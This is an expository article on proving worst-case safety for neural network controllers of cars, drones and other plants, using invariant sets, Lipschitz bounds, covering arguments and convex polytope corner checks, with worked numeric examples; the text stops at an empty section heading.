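# Worst-case safety guarantees for neural network controllers: Lipschitz bounds, convex safe sets and evidence from testing

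## Neural network controllers and what a safety guarantee claims

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that receives the state of a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a power grid, and outputs the next command to it. Machine learning researchers usually call it a policy. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its commands score well on examples or in simulation, so there is no written rule, such as "brake when the gap falls below 40 metres", that an inspector could read and check. Engineers who want to use such a network to control something dangerous therefore look for a proof about the trained network. Many of these proofs use one of two mathematical properties. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Convexity lets an engineer reason about a whole region of states or commands using its corners or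 boundaries.

### A car that keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control drives a car at a chosen speed and slows it down behind slower traffic. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation with three numbers that together make up the state: the speed of the following car, the speed of the car ahead, and the gap between them. The command is the force at the follower's wheels. The plant is the physical system under control, here the two cars on their road, and its dynamics are the equations that describe it. Wheel force and air drag change the follower's speed, and the difference between the two speeds changes the gap. The acceleration of the car ahead also enters the equations. It is the disturbance, because the follower cannot control it, and the model specifies only its largest braking rate and largest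 acceleration.

Write x for the state, u for the command, w for the disturbance and x⁺ for the state one time step later. The dynamics are then x⁺ = f(x, u, w). A controller π computes the command from the state, u = π(x), and putting the two together gives the closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, π(x), w), in which each step's output becomes the next step's input. Errors can feed on themselves here. A car that brakes slightly late finds itself in a tighter spot, perhaps one that hardly occurred in training, and the network has to produce its next command from there. (Ames and colleagues controlled their simulated car with an optimisation program and not a network, but nothing in the vocabulary depends on that.)

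The safe set contains the states that the system is allowed to occupy. For the car, Ames and colleagues base it on the "half the speedometer" driving rule, which requires the gap in metres to be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the gap must be at least 54 metres.

### Why one safe step is not enough

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 70 metres behind a lorry that keeps a steady 10 m/s. Neither braking nor acceleration can exceed a quarter of gravity, about 2.45 m/s². The state is legal with 16 metres to spare, and it will still be legal half a second later whatever the controller does. But the car can no longer brake in time to avoid the lorry. Slowing to the lorry's speed takes about 82 metres of closing distance, and the gap is only 70 metres. Even with full braking from the first instant and no steering, the car hits the lorry after about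 five seconds at a relative speed of 7.5 m/s.

The quarter-gravity limit comes from *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021), which reports simulations of two controllers on a similar problem. The controller designed without regard to the limit began braking at 5.0 seconds, reached the limit at 5.9 seconds and left the safe set. The one designed around the limit began braking at 2.9 seconds and stayed in the safe set throughout.

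The engineer needs an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If every step that starts in the set also ends in it, a trajectory that starts in the set stays there forever. Proving this one-step property for every state in the set therefore guarantees safety for all future time, provided the set lies within the safe set.

A set is control-invariant if some allowed controller could make it invariant. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control*, a 2020 paper on the same driving problem, defines both invariance and control invariance. It calls a set C control-invariant when, for every x in C, there exists an allowed command u such that f(x, u, w) lies in C for every allowed disturbance w. The order matters because the controller must choose u before w is known. For a fixed controller π, C is invariant when, for every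 x in C, π(x) is an allowed command and f(x, π(x), w) lies in C for every allowed w. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) treats the calculation of control-invariant sets as a game between command and disturbance, in which the largest such set contains exactly the states from which the command side can always win.

For the car behind the steady lorry, simple arithmetic gives this set if we ignore air drag. Under full braking, the required gap shrinks by 1.8 × 2.45 ≈ 4.4 metres each second, so closing speeds up to 4.4 m/s require no extra distance. At a higher closing speed c, the car needs (c − 4.4)²/4.9 metres more than the legal distance. A car travelling at 30 m/s behind a lorry at 10 m/s therefore needs about 104 metres instead of 54. It needs even more if the lorry may also brake.

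Whether a safe set is control-invariant depends on the plant as much as on the safety rule. In *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, Panja and Platzer (2026) model a following car that can set its speed directly, with no limit on how abruptly it changes. Their safe set requires only a fixed minimum gap, and the entire set is control-invariant because the follower can always command a speed of zero and the car ahead never reverses. Control invariance, they stress, concerns whether a safe command exists, so a trained network may still fail to output it.

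The safe action set of a state is the set of commands that keep the system in the safe set from that state, now and later. At the 104-metre edge it contains only full braking, and further back it contains a range of commands. A safety filter checks each of a controller's commands and changes any that would be unsafe.

Papers use the term "safe set" differently. Agrawal and Panagou use it for all the allowed states, as above, and call the part in which a controller can keep the system the "inner safe set". In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call the allowed states the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for a part where the system can remain.

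### Lipschitz constants and convex sets

The Lipschitz constant of a controller π is the smallest number L such that changing the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L times d. In symbols, ‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y, where the double bars measure size. Any larger number is a Lipschitz bound. For example, a controller that uses only the gap might command an acceleration of 0.2 × (gap − 54), capped at 2.45 m/s² in either direction. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.2, so a radar error of half a metre changes the command by at most 0.1 m/s². The number 10 is also a valid bound, but it limits the change only to 5 m/s², which is more than the full range of 4.9 m/s² from hardest braking to hardest acceleration, so it is useless here. A controller that coasts just above 54 metres and brakes fully just below has no Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps.

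When the state includes quantities in both metres and metres per second, the Lipschitz constant L depends on how we choose to weight one against the other.

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. That is, if x and y belong to the set, so does λx + (1 − λ)y for every λ between 0 and 1. The half-the-speedometer rule defines a convex set. For example, a speed of 10 m/s with a gap of 18 metres is legal, as is 30 m/s with 54 metres, and so is their midpoint, 20 m/s with 36 metres. The safe positions for passing an obstacle do not form a convex set. Passing two metres to its left is safe, and so is passing two metres to its right, but the average of the two hits the obstacle.

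A polytope is a bounded convex set with flat sides, which an engineer can describe by its corners or by linear inequalities. The distance rule, a top speed of 40 m/s and a radar range of 200 metres together limit the legal pairs of speed and gap to a polytope with corners at (0, 0), (0, 200), (40, 72) and (40, 200). Any linear quantity reaches its largest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to find its maximum. For example, twice the speed minus the gap equals 0, −200, 8 and −120 at the four corners, so it never exceeds 8 anywhere in the set. This shortcut can fail for nonlinear functions such as neural networks, and proofs that use convexity have to work around this.

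### Where the field comes from

Safety proofs for neural network controllers draw on research into invariant sets and on later research into how sharply a network's output can change. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo published a paper in German on invariant sets, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. For a system without control inputs, his condition for invariance is that the motion does not point outward anywhere on the set's boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace several independent rediscoveries of this condition, including two around 1970, and its later extension to systems with control inputs. Around 1970, research on invariant sets also began to cover unknown disturbances. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback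 control*, asked under what conditions feedback can keep an uncertain system in a given region for all time. Safety proofs for neural network controllers still address this question.

Interest in Lipschitz bounds for neural networks came decades later and owes much to a discovery about image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to search for the smallest change to a picture that would change a network's answer, and found changes that people could hardly see. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in two of their small networks, but changes crafted for each network, with an average size of about 0.06, caused an error on every image. They also bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of a larger network, and noted that a small enough bound rules such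 inputs out, while a large one does not show that they exist. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness mainly to the networks being close to linear. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, still list it among the known limitations of learned robot policies.

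### Three claims that sound alike

A car's controller can be robust, have an excellent record and be safe, but people easily confuse these three claims. Different evidence would refute each one.

A network is robust in the sense of Szegedy and colleagues if, for all inputs x and y within a small distance ε of each other, its outputs differ by at most δ. A single pair of inputs that violates this bound disproves robustness. The definition does not involve the dynamics f, so engineers call the property open-loop. Robustness therefore does not imply safety. A controller that commands zero acceleration in every state has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but a car using it will hit a slower vehicle ahead. Safety does not require a small Lipschitz constant either. Wang and colleagues describe safety filters that leave the controller's commands unchanged until the system reaches the boundary of a control-invariant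 set, then switch abruptly to a fallback command. Because of this jump, no Lipschitz bound exists and the commands can chatter, but in principle this filter interferes less than any other.

A test record shows how often the closed loop failed: k times in n runs, under conditions that were sampled deliberately or encountered in traffic. With some care, this becomes a statistical guarantee, which bounds the probability of failure, at a stated confidence, for conditions like those sampled. If 3,000 independent runs pass without a failure, the failure probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a system that failed once in a thousand runs would get through 3,000 of them only about 5% of the time. Refuting such a guarantee takes more crashes than the stated rate can explain, so one later crash is not enough. Crashes under new conditions do not count against the guarantee, because it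 does not apply there.

The value of a clean test record depends on whether one is more concerned with how often failures happen or with the worst case. The digit networks made no errors under random noise, but a search for bad inputs succeeded on every image. Ordinary traffic is not designed to expose a network's weak points, so a passenger may reasonably care more about how often failures happen. Someone worried about sabotage, or about a rare situation that a million cars will meet sooner or later, will care about the worst case. Deliberate searches for failures, which verification researchers call falsification, are more demanding than random tests, but Manganaris and colleagues note that a search that finds no failures provides no guarantee. Test records also include interaction data, which are records of a system or a person acting among other people, vehicles or objects in the real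 world. The crash statistics of driverless cars are the largest example.

Closed-loop safety means that when the network controls the plant, the state stays in the safe set at every time step, for every allowed starting state and every allowed sequence of disturbances. A proof of this is a worst-case guarantee. A single allowed starting state and sequence of disturbances that lead out of the safe set would refute the claim, however improbable they are. If the proof is sound and a car still collides on a real road, some assumption was false. For example, the proof may have assumed braking of at least a quarter of gravity when ice had reduced it below that. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation. They distinguish between constraints that are guaranteed,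 constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that a designer only encourages, for instance by penalising close approaches. Training with such penalties may produce a very safe network, but it doesn't prove that the network is safe.

To establish the "for all" in a safety guarantee, a verifier can try to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can reach from a set of starting states. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers calculate a larger set that encloses it. If the enclosure fits inside the safe set, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the controller may be unsafe, or the enclosure may be too large. Engineers call a valid method conservative when it rejects controllers that are safe. Ames and colleagues deliberately accepted some conservatism in their cruise control study, where they derived two formulas for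 the states from which the car can always brake in time. The simpler formula excludes some states that the more complicated one includes.

Even a car with three state variables has infinitely many states, so they cannot be checked one by one. A Lipschitz bound extends a check at one state to the states around it, so finitely many checks can cover the whole set. Convexity makes commands easier to check. If the safe action set is a polytope, a few linear inequalities determine whether a command belongs to it.

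## Proofs from Lipschitz bounds

A controller with a small Lipschitz constant can still cause a crash, so a safety proof needs more than the bound to show that the commands push the system in the right direction. The four common arguments differ mainly in where they get this extra information. We assume for now that the engineer knows the Lipschitz constants, though calculating them for a trained network is itself a hard problem.

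A plant with a single state variable is enough to try out all four arguments:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w

The state x is the deviation from a target value of zero. Without control, it grows by 20% at every step. The disturbance w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the safe set contains the states from −1 to 1. To keep the state safe for every possible w, the controller must bring it within 0.9 of zero before the disturbance acts. At x = 1, any command from −2.1 to −0.3 does this.

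### Sensor errors

The controller receives a measurement of the true state x. If the measurement is wrong by at most e, the command differs from the one the controller would give for x by at most L × e, by the definition of the Lipschitz constant L. In the example plant, the command enters the next state directly, so the next state also shifts by at most L × e. With e = 0.05, this bound is 0.05 for a controller with L = 1. For L = 50 it is 2.5, which is more than the full width of the safe set. For other plants, the bound is b × L × e, where b is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the command.

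*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) applies the same inequality to a controller that imitates an expert. Let ε be the largest difference between the learned command and the expert's command anywhere in the region of interest. The sensor error changes the learned command by at most Le, so the learned controller's command with a faulty sensor is within Le + ε of the command the expert would give with a perfect sensor.

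Lowering L shrinks the first term but can enlarge the second, because an expert that reacts sharply becomes harder to copy. In one of the vehicle simulations, the expert had a Lipschitz constant of 0.51, so a learner restricted to 0.1 could not reproduce it however many demonstrations it received.

### Errors over many steps

In a closed loop, the error from one step carries into the next. Let M be the Lipschitz constant of the whole loop, meaning the function that takes each state to the next. Two runs that start a distance d apart and meet the same disturbances are at most Mᵏ × d apart after k steps.

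Small differences in M compound over many steps. Over 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second, the initial difference can grow by a factor of about 13,800 if M = 1.1, but shrinks to at most about 0.006 of its original size if M = 0.95.

Most errors recur, however. If each step adds a new error of at most s, the deviation after k steps is at most

Mᵏd + s(1 + M + M² + … + Mᵏ⁻¹).

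The sum in brackets never exceeds 20 for M = 0.95, but it reaches about 138,000 after 100 steps for M = 1.1. Even an M below 1 may not be enough for safety. Suppose a controller for the example plant outputs zero at x = 0 and gives a loop with M = 0.95. Disturbances of 0.1 could then push the state as far as 20 × 0.1 = 2, well outside the safe set. The bound guarantees that the state stays within 1 only if M is at most 0.9.

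The obvious way to bound M is to add the plant's own sensitivity to the sensitivity that the controller contributes. This gives M ≤ a + bL, where a is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the state. The bound is valid but often useless. With the controller u = −x in the example plant, the loop without disturbance is x⁺ = 0.2x, so its true constant is 0.2, but the bound is 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. A bound that uses only the controller's Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller here, because u = +x has the same constant and produces x⁺ = 2.2x. For this plant, the bound is smallest at L = 0, where it equals 1.2 and the controller does nothing while the deviation grows. No controller with a constant below 0.2 can stop that growth.

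Al Makdah and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring deviations from the expert's closed loop, which they assume is stable. Suppose the learned loop is at state x and the expert's loop is at x*, a distance D away. Replacing the learned command at x with the expert's command at x shifts the next state by at most b(Le + ε). Both loops then follow the expert, and one step of the expert's loop multiplies D by at most its own constant M*. The new distance is therefore at most M*D + b(Le + ε). If M* = 0.95, b = 1 and Le + ε = 0.01, the learned loop always stays within 0.2 of the expert's path. The learned controller is therefore safe if the expert's path always stays inside the safe set and more than 0.2 from its boundary.

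Al Makdah and colleagues' first bound requires Le + ε to be small enough to keep the learned loop inside a ball around the target state, because ε applies only within that ball. They derive a second bound for experts whose M* exceeds 1. Such an expert may let two runs drift apart briefly before bringing both to the target, so the second bound uses the eventual convergence rather than the growth in a single step.

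### From one check to a whole region

A Lipschitz bound also limits how much the outcome can differ between a tested state and its neighbours. If the tested state passes with some margin, states close enough to it pass too.

In the example plant, suppose an engineer checks a state c and finds that the controller lands it within 0.5 of zero before the disturbance acts. The requirement was 0.9, so a margin of 0.4 remains. For any other state x,

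|(1.2x + π(x)) − (1.2c + π(c))| ≤ (1.2 + L)|x − c|.

The check therefore covers every state within 0.4/(1.2 + L) of c. For L = 1 this radius is about 0.18, so the engineer can cover the whole safe set by dividing it into six equal cells and checking the centre of each. For L = 50 the radius is about 0.0078, and the engineer needs 128 cells.

If all six checks succeed, every state from −1 to 1 leads to another state from −1 to 1, for every allowed disturbance. The safe set is then invariant, so the controller is safe forever. The controller u = −x passes easily because its six checked states lead to states between −0.17 and 0.17. Random runs without a failure, however many, could only bound the probability of failure.

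Six checks are enough only if the assumptions hold. If the true Lipschitz constant were 3 instead of 1, the landing point could change by 0.7 between the centre of a cell and its edge. A checked state that lands at 0.5 could then have a neighbour that lands at 1.2, and the six checks would not detect it.

The sum 1.2 + L is the same crude bound that failed over many steps. Its crudeness matters less here because the checks already account for the direction in which the controller pushes, and the bound only has to cover the short distance from a checked state to the edge of its cell.

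An engineer can often use fewer checks by adapting the cells to the margins. For u = −x, the states near zero have margins of almost 0.9, and three checks at −2/3, 0 and 2/3 are enough. But the method is conservative and cannot prove every safe controller safe. A controller that lands some state at exactly 0.9 is safe but leaves no margin there, and refining the grid does not help.

### The cost of more dimensions

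The number of cells multiplies with each added state variable. In the table, the margin and constants are unchanged, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable, so each check covers a cube.

| Lipschitz bound of the network | Radius covered by one check | Cells, 1 variable | Cells, 4 variables | Cells, 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 6 | 1,296 | 2.2 billion |
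| 5 | 0.065 | 16 | 65,536 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 50 | 0.0078 | 128 | 268 million | 2 × 10²⁵ |

At a million checks per second, the 2.2 billion cells in the first row take about 36 minutes, and the 2 × 10²⁵ cells in the last row take about 600 billion years. Raising the bound from 1 to 50 requires only 21 times as many checks with one variable, but it makes a proof infeasible with 12 variables. Halving the margin multiplies the number of checks with 12 variables by about 4,000, because the number of cells per variable is roughly inversely proportional to the margin.

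The same reasoning applies when the checked states come from a learner's demonstrations. Al Makdah and colleagues need a value for ε, the largest imitation error in the whole region, but they can measure the error only at demonstrated states. Suppose every state in the region lies within a distance ρ of some demonstrated state. Moving from a new state to that demonstrated state changes the learned command by at most Lρ and the expert's command by at most L*ρ, where L* is the expert's Lipschitz constant. The imitation error at the new state is therefore at most (L + L*)ρ plus the largest error at the demonstrated states.

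Their demonstrations start from random states, so by chance they may leave some areas uncovered. The theorem gives an upper bound on this probability, which falls as the number of demonstrations grows. The result is therefore a statistical guarantee over the draw of the demonstrations, but once they cover the region, the error bound applies to every state in it. Al Makdah and colleagues note that the probability bound becomes looser as the demonstrations get longer.

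### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the states with h ≥ 0 form the set the engineer wants to keep the system in. The proof requires that each state in this set has an allowed command that keeps h from falling too fast, and on the boundary from falling at all. Finding such a function by hand is difficult. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, train one on recordings of safe behaviour and use the covering argument to extend the proof beyond the recorded states. The Lipschitz constants in their proof are those of h and a formula built from it, not those of a network controller.

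Their training problem imposes requirements at finitely many points. At demonstrated states, h must exceed a positive margin. In a thin layer around the demonstrated region, h must lie below a negative margin, so that the certified set cannot extend into unexplored states. Finally, the expert's command at each demonstrated state must satisfy the barrier condition with a margin. Each requirement then also holds between the points, provided their spacing is smaller than the margin divided by the relevant Lipschitz constant. The demonstrations therefore also provide evidence that a safe command exists.

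The first two requirements are hard to meet together. h has to fall from the positive margin to the negative one over a short distance outwards, which forces its Lipschitz constant up, while the spacing condition needs that constant to be low. Lindemann and colleagues resolve this with a buffer zone in which they drop the positive requirement, which makes the certified set smaller. With the margins of 0.05 that they used in simulation and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the buffer would be 0.1 wide.

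Lindemann and colleagues also use the sensor-error argument. In one version, a neural network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre from camera images, with an assumed error of at most 0.1. The barrier condition must then hold at the estimated state with an extra margin equal to the condition's Lipschitz constant times 0.1. They chose the constants in this margin themselves, and the proof is valid only if the true constants are no larger than the chosen ones.

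The margin on the barrier condition in the simulations was 0.01. If the condition had a Lipschitz constant of 1, a full proof would need a demonstration within 0.01 of every state. The simulated car has four state variables, so a region one unit wide in each would need 50⁴, or 6.25 million, well-placed demonstrations.

Lindemann and colleagues accept that meeting every condition may be impossible in practice. Their algorithm turns the conditions into training penalties, checks how far the result satisfies them, and adjusts the settings if it falls short. In the driving simulator CARLA, one run ended in a collision on a course that was not in the training data, even though the controller was given the exact state. The theorem rules out such a collision if all its conditions hold, so at least one of them probably did not.

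### Fixing the commands in advance

The network's Lipschitz constant matters because the network reacts to the state. An engineer can remove the constant from the calculation by fixing the commands beforehand. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) do this in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* to certify reach-avoid sets. A reach-avoid set contains the states from which a controller can bring the system to a target without passing through an unsafe state, whatever the disturbance.

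Their procedure starts by running a trained network from one state in a simulation without disturbances and recording its commands. It then considers what would happen if the system replayed these commands from any state within a small radius r, with disturbances of size up to v. Let A be the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state and B its constant with respect to the disturbance. After t steps, the disturbed state is at most

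Aᵗr + Bv(1 + A + … + Aᵗ⁻¹)

from the simulated one. This is the many-step argument with the plant's constant in place of the closed loop's. If the simulated run keeps a larger margin than this from every unsafe state and ends far enough inside the target, the whole ball of starting states belongs to the reach-avoid set.

Li and colleagues apply the method to a drone that overtakes another on the way to a gate 0.3 metres in radius. The 12 state variables are the positions and velocities of both drones, and the acceleration of the other drone is uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². The horizon is 15 steps in this problem and 30 steps in a simulated motorway overtaking problem with 10 variables.

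A controller that replays fixed commands does not correct deviations from the planned run. In the example plant, A is 1.2. If the state starts within 0.1 of zero and the controller replays the commands from a planned run that stays at zero, the bound on the deviation grows to 0.22 after one step and 0.36 after two. By the sixth step it exceeds 1, so the proof fails. With the feedback u = −x, the deviation never exceeds 0.125. Fixed commands therefore suit short manoeuvres and plants that do not amplify deviations much.

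The method can run offline or during operation, but high dimensions are a much bigger obstacle offline, where the engineer has to cover a region with balls. Li and colleagues use a radius of 0.1 when they measure computing time. In 12 dimensions, covering a region one unit wide in each variable takes at least 750 billion balls of that size, because their volumes must add up to at least the volume of the region. During operation, a single ball around the current state is enough, and the computing time to certify it grows only polynomially with the dimension. Li and colleagues report that both of their certification methods can run ten times per second. The guarantee then covers only the present situation, and the system needs a safe fallback for when the check fails.

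The second method uses second-order cone programming, a kind of convex optimisation. It is slower but can certify more states. In simulation, every sampled run from a state certified this way succeeded. A few flight tests ended in crashes, which Li and colleagues attributed to low batteries or motion-tracking sensor failures. After they excluded these runs, the drone had succeeded from all 50 starting states. Neither result shows how much the Lipschitz calculation alone can certify.

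Li and colleagues also use a Lipschitz argument to make training easier. Their network learns a value function, whose sign indicates whether a state belongs to the reach-avoid set. Without discounting, this function can jump. In one of their examples, the plant is x⁺ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w), and the controller must reach a target below −1. It eventually succeeds from just under 0.5, but at 0.5 the worst disturbance can hold the state in place forever, so the value jumps there. To remove such jumps, they multiply outcomes t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. Differences between neighbouring states grow at most like 1.01ᵗ, so if γ × 1.01 is below 1, the discount outweighs the growth and the function becomes Lipschitz continuous. The discount does not change the function's sign, so in theory the set stays the same.

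A safety filter can also store its safe commands in advance. Suppose that in the example plant the stored command at x = 0.6 is −0.6, which moves the state to 0.12 and leaves a margin of 0.78. The same command is therefore safe at every state within 0.78/1.2 = 0.65 of the stored one, whichever network proposed the command it replaces. Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, build a filter that interpolates between stored safe commands, and test it on a model of a flexible aircraft wing. During training, model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead by optimisation, supplies limits within which every command is safe. In operation the filter does not run this optimisation, so it needs little computing power.

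Kostelac and colleagues claim the guarantee only for states near those seen in training, as expected from the covering argument. Their learner is a table of values rather than a neural network, but a filter of this kind does not depend on the source of the proposed command. Interpolation also requires that the average of two safe commands be safe, which is true whenever the safe action set is convex.

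### How large a Lipschitz constant can a stable loop tolerate?

So far, L has been a given number. Stability theory can also be used to calculate how large L can be while stability is still guaranteed. The calculation uses a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. If such a function exists, the system returns to its target.

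Leave out the disturbance in the example plant for a moment and take V = x². Split the command into a linear part and a network, u = −Kx + p(x), where p(0) = 0 and the network p has Lipschitz constant L. Then

|x⁺| = |(1.2 − K)x + p(x)| ≤ (|1.2 − K| + L)|x|,

so V falls at every step if L < 1 − |1.2 − K|. With K = 1.2, the linear part cancels the deviation completely and the network may have any constant below 1. With K = 0.5 the limit drops to 0.3. With K = 0 there is no limit that works, since a bound on the network alone cannot show that it pushes towards zero. The limit for K = 1.2 is exact: the network p(x) = x has a constant of 1 and gives x⁺ = x, which never returns to zero. If the disturbance is present and the state has to stay in the safe set, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.9.

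Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, do this calculation for nonlinear plants whose parameters may vary within known limits. They also divide the controller into a linear part and a network. For a given linear part and Lipschitz bound L, their condition is a linear matrix inequality, a type of convex condition that standard software can check. If it holds, one quadratic Lyapunov function proves stability for every network with that bound and every allowed variation of the parameters.

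Their algorithm starts with L = 0 and a safe region consisting of a single point. It raises L and enlarges the region in small steps, adjusting the linear part and the Lyapunov function each time. It stops when the condition fails or after a preset number of steps. In a two-variable example, it reached a limit of 1.1. During training, the algorithm scales down all the network's weights whenever an update pushes the network's Lipschitz bound above this limit. The trained network had a bound of 0.82.

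The result also implies safety. Since V can only decrease, a trajectory that starts where V is at most 0.33 stays in that region, which lies inside the example's safe set.

A longer search might have found a limit higher than 1.1, which Talukder and Kumar describe as maximal. Their search raised L by 0.055 at each step and stopped at 1.1 because it was set to run for only 20 steps. The limit also applies only to the network, not the whole controller. In the distance measure they use, the linear part alone has a Lipschitz constant of about 3.8. The theorem would give no guarantee for a network trained to act as the whole controller, even if its constant were below 1.1.

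The proof also assumes that the target state is an equilibrium for all parameter values. Talukder and Kumar ensure that the network outputs zero there by removing its bias terms, the constants that each neuron adds to its input. Most networks have bias terms, and the equilibrium may then move or cease to exist. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) instead use incremental conditions, which compare pairs of trajectories and need no fixed target. The conditions are that any two trajectories approach each other, and that the total squared difference between two outputs stays below a fixed multiple of the total squared difference between the inputs, plus a term for different starting states. The square root of this multiple is the incremental gain.

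The simplest incremental condition is the small-gain test, which requires the plant's gain times the network's Lipschitz bound to be below 1, so that a difference shrinks each time it goes around the loop. For the example plant with its linear part, the gain from the network's output to the state is 1/(1 − |1.2 − K|), so the test gives the same limit on L as the Lyapunov function did.

With more variables, the small-gain test usually does worse because it reduces the whole network to one number and ignores how the network's responses align with the plant's dynamics. But its size does not depend on the network's depth. More detailed tests describe every neuron and account for this alignment, but they become too large for deep or wide networks. Wang, Seiler and colleagues propose an intermediate test that includes the small-gain test as a special case and whose size depends only on the widths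 of the last two layers.

Incremental convergence alone does not make a system safe, since two trajectories can approach each other and both still hit a wall. Wang, Seiler and colleagues also give a counterexample in which trajectories converge to one another but not to any fixed point. To prove safety, an engineer also needs at least one trajectory known to be safe. For example, if a checked trajectory stays at least 0.3 from the boundary of the safe set, and a separate bound shows that neighbouring trajectories stay within 0.2 of that trajectory, then those neighbours are safe too.

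## Proofs from convex safe sets

With 12 state variables, the covering argument needed 2.2 billion checks even at a low Lipschitz bound. A box with 12 variables has only 4,096 corners, and for a linear plant, checking those corners is enough to prove that every state in the box has a safe command. This doesn't prove that a trained network will output a safe command, so engineers use convexity again to force the network's commands into the safe action set.

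### The corner argument

Take a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are matrices, and a polytope S with corners v₁, …, v_N. Suppose each corner vᵢ has an allowed command uᵢ such that Avᵢ + Buᵢ + w lies in S for every allowed disturbance w. Any state x in S is a weighted average of the corners, x = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_N v_N, with weights that are not negative and sum to 1. Give x the command with the same weights, u = λ₁u₁ + … + λ_N u_N. Because the plant is linear,

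Ax + Bu + w = λ₁(Av₁ + Bu₁ + w) + … + λ_N(Av_N + Bu_N + w).

Every bracket is a point in S, and S is convex, so their average is in S too. The blended command is also allowed if the set of allowed commands is convex, for example when each actuator has a lower and an upper limit. S is therefore control-invariant. Conversely, if S is control-invariant, every corner has a safe command, because every corner is in S. Gutman and Cwikel proved a version of this result in the 1980s, according to the survey *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024).

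*Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) gives a small plant to try the test on. It has a position x₁ and a speed x₂, with x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂⁺ = x₂ + u. Both must stay between −1 and 1, and the command u must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The square of allowed states fails the test at the corner (1, 1), where the next position is 2 whatever the command.

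Adding the constraints |x₂| ≤ 0.5 and |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1 reduces the square to a hexagon with corners (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (−1, 0.5) and their negatives. At each corner the command −x₂ stops the motion, and the next states are (1, 0), (1, 0), (−0.5, 0) and their negatives, all inside the hexagon. These six checks prove that the hexagon is control-invariant. The state (0.75, 0.25) lies halfway between the first two corners, so its command is the average of theirs, −0.25, which leads to (1, 0).

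The corner commands here fit the formula u = −x₂, but *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (2022) notes that a single affine formula (a linear function plus a constant) cannot always match them. When it cannot, the controller has to find weights for the current state. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) describes one method, which divides the polytope into simplices (generalizations of triangles to higher dimensions) and looks up the one that contains the state. With more than three state variables, there can be far more simplices than faces, so a compact neural network is an attractive replacement for the lookup table.

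### Why the corners do not certify a network

Nothing forces a network's output between two corners to be a blend of its outputs at those corners. Recall the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with disturbances up to 0.1 and a safe set from −1 to 1. The network

π(x) = −10 max(0, x − 0.95) + 10 max(0, −x − 0.95)

outputs −0.5 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = −1, so it passes at both corners. But it outputs zero everywhere between −0.95 and 0.95. At x = 0.9 the next state is therefore 1.08 even without a disturbance, which is outside the safe set.

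This network consists of two ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Any ReLU network divides the state space into polytopes on which its output is affine. Within each polytope, the output is a weighted average of the values at the corners, so it is enough to check the corners of all the polytopes. In the example, the corners are −1, −0.95, 0.95 and 1, and the check at 0.95 reveals the fault because that state leads to 1.14.

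Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, turn this into an exact test for linear plants in continuous time. Nagumo's condition lets them check only the boundary, because a continuous motion cannot leave the set without crossing it. They intersect each face of the safe polytope with each linear region of the network and check, at every corner of the resulting pieces, that the motion does not point outwards. The set is invariant if and only if all these checks succeed. The same check with the sign reversed works for obstacles cut out of the polytope, so the safe set need not be convex. The number of linear regions grows faster than any polynomial in the number of neurons, but the method saves time by skipping regions that do not touch the boundary.

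### Three ways to force a safe command

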